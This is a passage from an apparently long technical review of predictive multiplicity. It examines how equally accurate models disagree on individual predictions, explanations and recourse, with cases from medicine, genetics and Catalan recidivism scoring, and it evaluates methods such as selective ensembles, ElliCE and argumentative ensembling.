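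Performance fell and became more varied, especially with both changes together. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that these changes have some relevance to health, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contain some medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day predicted just as well on ordinary data, so the networks did not need to rely on it to be accurate.

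This evidence concerns robustness, and it also shows that networks trained the same way can differ in how much they depend on hospital routine. It does not show whether an explanation method would have revealed the difference to a doctor.

### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a disease or other trait. Many variants are so highly correlated that developers group them and keep one variant from each group. Which variant they keep hardly affects accuracy in the population that supplied the data, as the theory for linear models suggests. In another population, however, that variant may no longer be a good substitute for the one that has the biological effect.

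D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of representative genetic variants, using data from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They then tested the scores on new British participants and on participants they classed as "non-British". The scores performed similarly in the British group but varied far more in the other. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), so the scores' British ranks explained about 2% of the variation in their non-British ranks. A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

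Genetic scores from different research groups differ more in the variants they include. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared two published scores each for breast cancer, hypertension and dementia. For each condition, at least 20% of the variants in the older score had no match or close substitute in the newer one, yet the two scores' AUCs hardly differed.

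In *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024) calculated 48 genetic risk scores for heart disease for 171,095 participants in a US research programme. Forty-six of the scores performed equivalently in predicting who had the disease, within a margin of 0.02 for both AUC and the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities). But 20% of participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another.

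That percentage depends heavily on the number of scores. With 46 unrelated scores, about 82% of people would land in both extremes at least once. A better measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all scores give each person the same risk. It was 0.373, which Abramowitz and colleagues describe as poor agreement. In two other biobanks, the sets of equivalent scores were different, but they also gave the same person different risks.

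However, the standard of equivalence was loose. About 10.3% of the participants had heart disease, so a model that gave everyone a 10.3% risk would have a Brier score of 0.092. A margin of 0.02 is more than a fifth of that. With a stricter margin, fewer scores would probably count as equivalent, and those scores would probably agree with each other more often.

Penn Medicine said in a news release about the study that patients could receive conflicting advice depending on which score is used. The concern is plausible because companies already sell such scores and doctors may use them when deciding on prevention. But Abramowitz and colleagues compared only risk estimates and did not observe what doctors advised or what patients did.

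### Newer evidence from medical models

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent retraining experiment on medical images. The researchers trained 1,500 networks on five public image collections, with a group of 50 for each combination of collection and network type. Networks in a group differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which at least one network in a group disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2%, for one network type on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

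The higher figure comes partly from a generous definition of "equally valid". Lockfisch and colleagues counted networks as equally valid if the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped, and these intervals were wide because the test set had only 156 ultrasound images. For one network type, the best error rate was 9.6%, but a network with an error rate above 20% could still count as equally valid.

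A paired test, which compares two networks image by image, is better at detecting differences. On abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks of one type were indistinguishable from the best one by this test. That figure probably overstates the differences, because a network chosen for its high score probably owes part of that score to luck. When Lockfisch and colleagues instead used the first network they had trained as the reference, the figure was 67%.

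Larger networks can represent more varied rules, so they might disagree with one another more. The table compares 50 small and 50 large networks of the same family. The last column shows how the share of images on which all 50 networks of each size agreed changed from small to large.

| Images | Training images | Accuracy, small (%) | Accuracy, large (%) | Change in full agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
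| Blood cells | 11,959 | 99.0 | 99.1 | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 95.2 | 95.9 | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 86.7 | 91.1 | +9.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | 83.0 | 82.8 | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasounds | 546 | 84.7 | 89.1 | +12.8 |

As with decision trees, higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement, and agreement improved substantially only where accuracy did. But networks that agree can still be wrong, since all of them misclassified some of the chest X-rays in the same way.

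Lockfisch and colleagues measured only predictions, not explanations or effects on treatment or patients. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence on explanations by comparing SHAP rankings across models fitted to resampled medical data. On data from the Framingham heart study, the two blood-pressure measurements ranked as the most important features in one model and near the bottom in some others. However, models fitted to different resamples may differ in accuracy, so some of this variation may come from worse models.

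*Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* compares QRISK3, a tool that British doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with a model that also accounts for variation between medical practices. The treatment threshold was a 10% risk. Among patients to whom QRISK3 gave a risk of 8.5–9.5%, the other model put 19.7% above the threshold. Among those at 10.5–11.5%, it put 24.4% below. These differences could affect treatment, but they do not show that any patient's treatment changed. They are predictive multiplicity only if the two models are similarly accurate.

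Patients and doctors would seldom notice this variation. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, most clinical models give a single risk figure with no indication of its uncertainty, even though many were developed from datasets too small to produce stable predictions.

### Reoffending scores in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 features to estimate the chance that a prisoner will reoffend after release, and classifies the risk as low, medium or high. Prison staff consider the result in evaluations that inform court decisions on parole and conditions of imprisonment. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) used Catalan Department of Justice records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. The study counted a person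 as a reoffender if they committed a new crime within five years of release and returned to prison for it.

Singh and Castillo did not retrain RisCanvi itself, which is a logistic regression. They looked for simple scoring systems that could replace it. Such a system gives each feature a whole number of points and predicts reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. They searched as follows:

1. An optimization program looked for the most accurate scoring system, using an error measure that gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight. No feature could have negative points, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. They ran the program with ten seeds, for four hours each.
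2. Starting from each result, a second program searched among systems with an error at most one percentage point higher. It looked for those with the smallest differences in error rates between demographic groups.
3. They kept the systems that came within 5% of the best result on this fairness measure. Across the ten seeds, this gave 78 systems.

They then applied all 78 systems to the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems chosen at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, the prediction depended on which system was used. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

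To put the 91% in context, Singh and Castillo calculated the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If μ is K times the average error rate and δ is the fractional part of μ, the average agreement is therefore at least

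1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

For 78 systems with an average error rate of 35%, about the same as that of the systems found in the first step, this gives an expected agreement of 54%. The observed agreement is much higher because the systems tend to make mistakes about the same people.

But the search may also have understated how much good systems disagree. Singh and Castillo kept only systems with non-negative points and similar error rates across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement. Neither program had proved its solution optimal when it reached its time limit, and the search did not list every good system, so it may have missed some that would disagree more.

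Singh and Castillo also found that the points for individual features varied considerably among the 78 systems, even though the predictions mostly agreed. A feature's contribution depends directly on its points, so explanations based on these contributions must differ for at least some people. Singh and Castillo did not calculate how much they differ for each person. Because the systems cannot assign negative points, they cannot show the sign reversals that Brunet and colleagues found in credit models, but a feature may count heavily in one system and not at all in another.

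Giving a feature no points would also affect recourse. Some of the 43 features can change in prison, such as education and conflicts with other inmates. If a new model gave education no points, a prisoner who had studied to lower their score would get no reduction for it. Singh and Castillo raise this possibility, but they had too little data to study repeated assessments or model updates, and they did not test recourse.

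For the conflicting predictions, they propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 systems produces, since the law generally resolves doubt in favour of the accused. Compared with the individual systems from the first step, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Under this rule, two prisoners could also receive reasons based on different scoring systems.

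### The missing field evidence

None of the studies described so far followed people through a real change of model. None covered a lender that gave applicants reasons or advice, then replaced its model and recorded what happened when those applicants returned. RisCanvi is in daily use, but Singh and Castillo worked with past records, and prison staff never used the 78 alternatives.

Past records are enough to show that an outcome depended on an arbitrary choice. For example, a lender can retrain its model on the same data with a different random seed and check whether the main reason for an old rejection changes. Researchers can also count how many past applicants this affects and test whether following the old advice would satisfy the new models.

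Such counts do not show how often people are affected in practice. A lender that replaces its model may also change its data sources, features and approval threshold, so its real models may differ more than retrained copies do. They may differ less if the lender rejects new models that change too many decisions. A different risk score also need not change a doctor's or parole board's decision.

The largest gap in the evidence on recourse concerns what applicants do. A transfer test changes a few entries in an old application and keeps the rest fixed. A real applicant may make only half of the recommended change, or may save the recommended amount but lose a job in the meantime. Application records do not show whether a person understood the advice or tried to follow it.

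Outcomes are also missing for many of the people who most need explanations and recourse. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Two models that are equally accurate for borrowers may therefore differ in accuracy for rejected applicants. Medical records have a related problem, since a patient whom a model flags may receive treatment that prevents the predicted illness.

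A lender could collect much of the missing evidence by keeping its old models and recording the reasons and advice it gives. Suppose it advises 1,000 rejected applicants and then replaces its model. Of the 200 who return, 120 have followed the advice. The new model rejects 30 of these, all of whom the old model would now approve, so the advice failed for 25% of those who followed it and came back. The lender could then retrain the new model with different random seeds. If nearly every version rejects the same 30 people, the likely cause is the new data or a deliberate change in the model. Disagreement among the versions would mean that the rejections depend partly on chance. The lender would still not know how many of the other 800 had followed the advice and applied elsewhere.

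## Tests of explanations that combine many models

When a lender's retrained models produce different reasons for the same decision, the lender can use all the models instead of picking one. It can take a vote across them, report how a feature's importance varies among them, or state only the conclusions they share. Researchers have developed and tested a method for each option.

### Voting and abstaining

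An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Ganesh and colleagues describe ensembles as a widely recommended but resource-intensive response to arbitrary choices in training. An ensemble can also be arbitrary. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that its members are a random draw from the good models, so another draw may give the same person a different prediction. For example, a vote of 6 to 4 could easily become 4 to 6 if ten models were trained with new seeds.

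The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues refuse to decide such cases. For each person, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the votes of n models that differ only in their seed or in one missing training record.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular outcomes.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of those votes were the toss of a fair coin.
4. If the probability is at most α, usually 0.05, return the majority outcome. Otherwise abstain.

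With ten models, a vote of 9 to 1 has a probability of 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ = 0.021, so the ensemble decides. A vote of 8 to 2 has a probability of 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/2¹⁰ = 0.109, so it abstains. With five models, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so the ensemble always abstains. Larger ensembles can decide with proportionally smaller majorities, needing only 12 of 15 votes or 15 of 20.

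Black and colleagues prove that, for any input, the ensemble has at most an α chance of returning an outcome other than the one most models from the pipeline would choose. The majority of models may still be wrong about the person. This limit includes the cases in which the ensemble abstains, so it does not apply to the decisions alone. If 51% of all possible models would approve an applicant, an ensemble of ten would abstain about 98% of the time, but 42% of its rare decisions would be rejections.

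Two selective ensembles seldom make opposite decisions, because each would need a clear majority. With ten models each, the chance is about 1 in 4,300 even for an applicant on whom the models split evenly. More often, one ensemble decides and the other abstains. Black and colleagues prove that, counting both kinds of disagreement, two ensembles differ on at most a fraction 2(α + β) of people on average, where β is the abstention rate.

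They tested the method by training 500 networks with different seeds on each of five tabular datasets and drawing 24 ensembles at a time. The table gives their results for ensembles of 20. The first column of figures shows the share of people on whom at least two of the 24 single models disagreed, and the second shows the same for the 24 ordinary ensembles. The last two compare accuracy, counting each abstention as an error. All figures are percentages.

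| Dataset | Disagreement, single models | Disagreement, ordinary ensembles | Abstentions, selective ensembles | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 74.7 | 66.4 |
| Adult (income) | 8.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Seizure | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| Warfarin | 9.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 82.2 | 81.0 |

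Whenever two selective ensembles both made a decision, they agreed. But they abstained about as often as ordinary ensembles disagreed, so the method mostly replaces conflicting decisions with abstentions. This loses few correct decisions because, judging by the accuracy figures, an ordinary majority vote would have been right in only 50–58% of the cases where the selective ensembles abstained.

Someone still has to decide the cases on which an ensemble abstains, and these may not be spread evenly across groups. On German Credit, the ensembles abstained on 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones. With abstentions counted as errors, the accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 10.0 points for single models to 14.7 for ensembles. The gaps on the other datasets changed by about a point or less. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so its figures are the least reliable.

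The guarantee covers decisions but not explanations, because models that make identical decisions can have very different gradients. Black and colleagues therefore measured attributions separately, using plain gradients. On the seizure data, where the networks were about 97.5% accurate, two networks' top five features for the same recording overlapped by 12%, slightly less than the 14% overlap between one network's top five features for two different recordings.

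Averaging the gradients within each ensemble roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and agreement kept rising as ensembles grew. Most of the gain came from averaging. Abstention helped markedly only where it was frequent, as on German Credit, because it removed the people whose explanations were least stable.

### Pooling importance over resampled data

Selective ensembles explain individual decisions. To learn which features matter in general, a scientist could instead use model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set, but this range can change greatly with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 124 records with replacement from a simulated dataset of 124, and repeated this 500 times. The number of near-optimal trees varied from ten to over ten thousand across resamples. One feature's importance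 ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that good models can do without it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that they all need it.

To build the Rashomon Importance Distribution for a feature, the method finds the full Rashomon set for each resample of the data and measures the share of models in which the feature's importance is at most some value k. It then averages these shares over the resamples. Repeating this for every k gives the full distribution, from which a researcher can calculate an average, a range or the probability that the importance is above zero.

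Suppose income has positive importance in 1 of 2 good models in the first resample, 4 of 4 in the second and 3 of 10 in the third. The method averages the three shares to get (0.5 + 1 + 0.3)/3 = 60%. Pooling all 16 models would give 50%, because the third resample has the most good models and would count most. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method because replacing even one record can change a single model's importance values.

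Donnelly and colleagues prove two results about it, and the first needs few assumptions. To get within t of the value that infinitely many resamples would give, with probability 1 − δ, a researcher needs at least

ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

resamples. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738. This result concerns only the number of resamples. If the original data are unrepresentative, the answer will be stable and wrong.

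The second result connects the distribution to the process that generated the data. It needs the strong assumption that as the losses of the good models approach those of the true process, their importance values also approach the true ones. Donnelly and colleagues show that this assumption is realistic for some classes, including linear models. But the differences in loss may have to be very small before the importance values are close. In the loan example, Rule B is nearly as accurate as Rule C but ignores income, which Rule C relies on heavily.

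In simulations with known answers, the method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four existing methods. It was better at estimating how important each feature was. Donnelly and colleagues computed intervals from one dataset, then calculated each feature's true importance on 500 new datasets from the same process. Their intervals contained the true importance 95% of the time, whereas every other method compared at this stage almost always missed it for at least one feature. The intervals were also more repeatable. On noisy data, the typical overlap between intervals from two independent datasets was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, against less than 0.55 for model class reliance and for variable importance clouds.

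They also used the method to look for genes that predict high levels of HIV activity in infected cells. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had previously linked to HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. The method also identified three genes with known links to the virus. Model class reliance would have missed LINC00486, because its range for that gene included zero in 96.2% of the resamples.

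The 96.2% figure is evidence that good models do not need this gene, although Donnelly and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence that they do. A range that includes zero means that at least one near-optimal tree gets no benefit from the gene. Going by the 78.4% figure, most good trees do benefit from it, which is a good reason to study it in the laboratory, but that figure counts duplicate trees separately. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them gives little information about how the result would change with other people.

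### Features that nobody recorded

Resampling the data cannot show how a missing feature would have changed an explanation. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the FICO credit data. The percentage of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance seems important when it is the only feature in the model, but the interval for its importance includes zero once the model includes other features. Features outside the dataset could have the same effect on those that still seem important.

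Their method, UNIVERSE, continues the group's earlier work and gives bounds that allow for this. Suppose a lender's data omit employment status, and the true relationship follows one rule for employed applicants and another for unemployed ones. The analyst sets a limit on the error that either rule would make if applied to everyone. Both rules then belong to the set of all models with error below that limit, so the importance of income under each rule must lie within the range of values for that set. UNIVERSE calculates this range and widens it to account for sampling error. It then widens the range again by a second limit, which caps how much a rule's importance values can differ between the group it describes and everyone else.

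UNIVERSE produces a range of importance values, so it does not show how common each value is among good models. In tests on four partly simulated datasets, the intervals contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. But these tests used the correct values for the two limits that UNIVERSE takes as inputs. In practice, an analyst has to guess them, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds if a guess is too low.

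The guess changes the result on the credit data. Every near-optimal tree relies on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies, and the best tree has an error rate of 29%. If the analyst allows for hidden groups whose rules have error rates of up to 32%, the range for this score reaches zero. This shows only that the data cannot rule out a replacement for the score, although Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace it. A bank would have to collect a new feature to find out whether it could do so.

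### Keeping only what all models agree on

Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements about an explanation on which all near-optimal models agree. For each person, they first check that all the models place the prediction on the same side of the average. They then keep the features whose attributions have the same sign in every model, and rank one feature above another only if every model gives it the larger attribution.

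Suppose three near-optimal models explain one rejected application as follows:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Income | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Savings | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Age | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

In all three models, missed payments, income and savings counted against the applicant, and missed payments counted most. Income and savings cannot be ranked against each other because their order differs between models, with savings ahead of income in Model 2. Age is left out because the models differ on whether it counted for or against the applicant. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided.

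Checking three models is easy, but a linear Rashomon set contains infinitely many. Laberge and colleagues solve this by calculating the most extreme values in the set. If a quantity is a weighted sum of the model's weights, a·w, its extremes over the ellipsoid are

a·w* ± √(ε aᵀΣ⁻¹a).

A statement survives if it holds at both extremes. For the applicant with income −0.30 and savings −0.15 in the regression example, what survives depends on the correlation between the two features:

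- At a correlation of 0, both features lower the score, and income lowers it more.
- At 0.9, both features lower the score, but they cannot be ranked.
- At 0.99, neither feature has an agreed sign, and the only surviving statement is that the score is below average.

The tolerance has a similar effect, because a larger tolerance admits more models that can contradict a statement. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of statements that remain against the tolerance, and choosing a tolerance beyond which small increases remove few additional statements.

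Laberge and colleagues did this for a model of house prices and allowed $200 of additional error. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the near-optimal models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all of these models, the poor overall quality and very small first floor were among the most important reasons for the low price. The lack of a garage also lowered the best model's prediction, but this was not true of some of the others, so the explanation leaves it out. Before fitting the models, they had removed features that correlated strongly with others, which probably made agreement more likely.

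One test for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, uses 1,000 trained trees and covers every forest made from at least m of them, where m is chosen so that all these forests meet the tolerance. The lowest attribution that any such forest can give a feature is the average of the m lowest attributions among the trees. This is fast to calculate, but the test covers only part of the Rashomon set, so a statement may pass even though a good forest outside that part contradicts it.

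### Average, distribution or partial ranking

On average across the models in the three-model table, income mattered more than savings. A distribution would show that income mattered more in two of the three. The partial ranking does not order the two features.

The average is the easiest summary to read, but it is also the most likely to mislead because it ranks every pair of features however much the models disagree. Researchers often add the variance across models as a warning. Laberge and colleagues object that nobody knows how large the variance must be to make a particular comparison untrustworthy. Their partial rankings never contradict the average as long as every averaged model is within the tolerance, because if all the models agree on the signs of two features and on which is larger, their average must have the same signs and order.

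A distribution keeps the most information, but its percentages depend on how the researcher counts the models. Adding a second copy of Model 2 would reduce the share of models that rank income above savings from two in three to one in two. The partial ranking would stay the same, because a copy does not change whether all the models agree. However, the partial ranking omits a statement that thousands of models support if a single model contradicts it, even if no developer would ever have trained that model.

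A scientist choosing which genes to test next would probably learn most from a distribution, because the aim is to rank uncertain leads and an experiment will follow. A partial ranking is better for statements that someone will rely on without further checks.

### Whether a combined explanation describes any real model

In the table, the average attributions match none of the three models. If the lender uses Model 2 but gives applicants the averages, it will tell this applicant that income counted for more than savings, which is false for Model 2. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) proposes testing directly for this problem in genetics by checking whether any single fitted model contains all the genes that a researcher reports.

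The problem disappears if the lender also decides with the average of the models' scores. Shapley values are additive, so the average of the models' Shapley values is the Shapley value of their average score. For example, averaging the scores of Rule A and Rule B gives half the sum of income and savings. This average has the same sign as Rule C's score, so the combined system makes the same decisions as Rule C. The averaged attributions correctly describe the combined system.

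Averaged attributions explain the models' average score, so they may not explain a decision made by vote. Suppose the cut-off for approving a loan is a 50% chance of repayment. Nine models each put an applicant's chance at 55%, and a tenth puts it at 1%. The vote is 9 to 1 in favour, which is enough for a selective ensemble to approve the loan, but the average chance is 49.6%, which would lead to rejection. Black and colleagues' averaged gradients have this weakness. The lender could avoid it by computing Shapley values for the share of models that vote to approve. An applicant seeking recourse would need to win enough votes. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) addresses a related task, the search for changes that satisfy many models at once.

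Consensus statements have an advantage if the lender uses only one model, because whatever all near-optimal models agree on is also true of that model, provided it is near-optimal. A lender using any of the three models could truthfully say that missed payments counted most. But the consensus can leave out a feature that mattered a great deal in the lender's model.

That condition is not met when researchers cannot examine the model in use. Laberge and colleagues studied the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who received a 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three, who received a 3. Their best model of the scores attributed the difference partly to race. Some models with a loss up to 2% higher gave race the opposite sign, but age was the most important reason in all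 of them. The scores can therefore be explained without counting race against the younger man, though Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show how COMPAS produced them, because their models used seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

When the aim is to learn about the data, it does not matter that no one uses the combined model, because a claim such as "income predicts repayment" is about borrowers. The test is whether the combined explanation comes closer to the truth, and simulations by Donnelly and colleagues suggest that it can.

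A combined explanation can still be wrong about the data. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proposes using language models to merge many explanations into one. It considers the objection that the result has the same weaknesses as any other single explanation, and responds that independent explanations make different mistakes, so it takes a larger change in the data to expose an error in their consensus. But models fitted to the same records are not fully independent. If the records omit employment status, every model may attribute its effect to income, and the explanations will agree despite the error.

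## Tests of recourse designed to satisfy many models

A lender that may replace its model could look for advice that works under every candidate model. In the loan example, the rejected applicant has income −0.30 and savings −0.15. Rule A requires income of at least 0, Rule B requires savings of at least 0, and Rule C requires the sum of the two to be at least 0. The smallest change that satisfies all three rules raises income by 0.30 and savings by 0.15, and its length is √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.335.

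The smallest changes that satisfy each rule separately have lengths of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.318. An applicant who can manage a change of at most 0.32 can satisfy any one of the rules, but not all three at once. So someone can have recourse under every model the bank might use and still have no single change that works whichever one it uses.

### ElliCE and the worst model in an ellipsoid

Turbal and colleagues approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid. Their method, ElliCE, looks for the shortest change that even the least favourable model in the ellipsoid would accept. Let θ̂ be the weights of the best linear model and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The ellipsoid contains all weights θ for which

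½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε.

A model approves the changed application x if its score θ·x reaches a threshold t. The lowest score in the ellipsoid follows in three steps:

1. Write θ = θ̂ + H^(−1/2) v. The condition above becomes ‖v‖² ≤ 2ε, so v can be any point in a ball of radius √(2ε).
2. The score becomes θ̂·x + v·(H^(−1/2) x), and only the last term depends on the choice of model.
3. That term is smallest when v has the full length √(2ε) and points directly against H^(−1/2) x.

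The worst-case score is therefore

θ̂·x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

The best model's score has to exceed the threshold by at least the square root. This square root is large when x lies in a direction in which the loss is nearly flat, because the data do little to determine the weights in that direction.

In the regression version of the loan example, the best model's weights are both 0.5, the tolerance is 0.01 and the threshold is 0. If income and savings are uncorrelated, the shortest robust change moves the applicant to income −0.036 and savings 0.048. The best model gives this point a score of 0.006 and the penalty is also 0.006, so the worst model's score is exactly 0. The change is 0.330 long, compared with 0.318 for the best model alone. At a correlation of 0.99, the length is 0.335 and the applicant ends up at (0, 0), as with the three rules.

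Robustness adds little to the required length here, partly because none of these models has an intercept, so they all give the average applicant a score of 0. If near-optimal models may also add a constant to everyone's score, the required length rises to 0.46 for uncorrelated features and 0.47 at a correlation of 0.99, nearly 50% more than the best model requires.

The ellipsoid is exact for squared loss, but Turbal and colleagues use logistic loss, for which it is only an approximation. For neural networks, they freeze every layer except the last and apply the same formula to the last layer's inputs. The guarantee then covers only networks that share the frozen layers. Retraining with a new seed changes every layer, so the guarantee generally does not cover the resulting network.

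### How ElliCE performed

Turbal and colleagues tested two versions of the method on nine datasets, covering lending, health, reoffending and standard benchmarks. One version searches freely for a new point. The other computes the worst-case score of every training record and recommends the nearest one that passes, so the advice describes a realistic person.

ElliCE was compared with four other robust methods. T:Rex measures how stable a network's output is around a point. An interval method lets all of a network's weights vary within fixed limits, and ROAR also guards against limited changes in the weights. PROPLACE sets such limits and also requires the advice to be plausible.

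The table gives some results for neural networks. "Accepted" is the percentage of recommendations that every network in a test group accepted. One group came from retraining with new seeds. Turbal and colleagues made the other by pushing a trained network's weights in damaging directions until the training loss reached its limit, 10% above the original. The FICO and COMPAS recommendations are training records, and those for diabetes come from the free search.

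| Dataset | Method | Accepted, retrained | Distance | Accepted, perturbed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | ElliCE | 100 | 3.53 | 100 | 5.06 |
| FICO | Interval method | 100 | 4.00 | 95.7 | 5.70 |
| FICO | T:Rex | 83.0 | 3.12 | 0.1 | 2.77 |
| COMPAS | ElliCE | 100 | 1.12 | 43.0 | 1.79 |
| COMPAS | Interval method | 100 | 1.20 | 77.5 | 2.31 |
| COMPAS | T:Rex | 42.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.60 |
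| Diabetes | ElliCE | 98 | 2.15 | 98 | 3.22 |
| Diabetes | T:Rex | 94 | 2.47 | 94 | 4.18 |
| Diabetes | ROAR | 86 | 1.86 | 31 | 1.86 |
| Diabetes | PROPLACE | 48 | 2.01 | 8 | 2.01 |

ElliCE did best or tied for best in most of these comparisons, and on the diabetes data it beat T:Rex while recommending smaller changes. The exception is COMPAS with perturbed weights, where the interval method did much better, though a version of ElliCE with stronger regularization reached 99.8%. But on the Parkinson's disease data, only 61% of that version's recommendations satisfied every retrained network, about the same as for ROAR (59%) and T:Rex (58%). So recommendations guaranteed to work for every model in the ellipsoid can still fail often after ordinary retraining.

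Each method has a setting that controls how cautious it is. Turbal and colleagues tuned this setting on validation data to maximize validity and robustness, so the high acceptance rates partly reflect tuning for the kind of test that followed. A lender that doesn't know how its next model will differ could not tune the setting as well.

The formula makes ElliCE fast. On FICO, it processed a validation set in 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.0 for T:Rex and 242 for the interval method. On the Parkinson's data, however, its free search was slower than T:Rex, taking 112 seconds compared with 26.

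An example from the German Credit dataset shows why robust advice also needs limits on what may change. The applicant was 44 and wanted to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months. The closest robust change required the applicant to be 54 and to borrow 7,584 marks over 37 months. When age and other fixed features were held constant, the advice was to borrow 7,073 marks over 35 months and have a registered telephone.

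### Argumentative ensembling

A bank could also use several models together and decide by majority vote. It would then need to give applicants advice that suits the models behind the decision. If it passes on the recommendations from every model in the majority, some may not work for all of those models. Keeping only the recommendations that work for all of them may leave none.

Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, proposed choosing the models and the recommendations together. They borrow from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents conflicting claims as a network of attacks and supports. With equally preferred models, the rules are as follows:

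- Two models attack each other if they make different decisions about the applicant.
- A model and a recommendation attack each other if the recommended change would not alter that model's decision.
- Each model and its own recommendation support each other.

The method returns the largest group that contains no conflict and can counter every attack from outside. If the bank prefers some models, for example because they are simpler or more accurate, a less preferred model cannot attack a more preferred one.

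In the loan example, all three rules reject the applicant, so only their recommendations can conflict. Suppose Rules A and C each recommend the smallest change that would reverse their decision, but Rule B recommends raising savings by 0.45 instead of 0.15.

| Recommendation | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A: income +0.30 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| From B: savings +0.45 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
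| From C: both +0.225 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Rule A conflicts with the recommendations from Rules B and C, and both of those rules conflict with A's recommendation. Rules B and C are compatible with each other's recommendations, so the largest compatible group contains these two rules and their recommendations. The applicant can follow either recommendation, but Rule A would still reject the application.

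If Rule B recommends its smallest change, an increase of 0.15 in savings, Rule C rejects it. Rule B still accepts Rule C's recommendation, but no two rules now accept each other's recommendations. Each compatible group then contains one rule and its recommendation, and the method picks one of the three groups at random. It never finds the change that satisfies all three rules, because it only selects from the recommendations it receives.

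Jiang and colleagues prove that the method always returns at least one model and one recommendation, that the chosen models agree about the applicant, and that every chosen recommendation works for every chosen model. The method can go against the majority. In one example, three of five models reject an applicant, but given the bank's preferences among the models, too many of the rejecting models' recommendations conflict. The largest compatible group is the two models that approve, so the applicant gets the loan.

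This is a strange reason to approve someone, because how well the models' recommendations fit together has no obvious connection with whether the applicant will repay. A bank could avoid the problem by taking the vote first and applying the method only to the models on the winning side.

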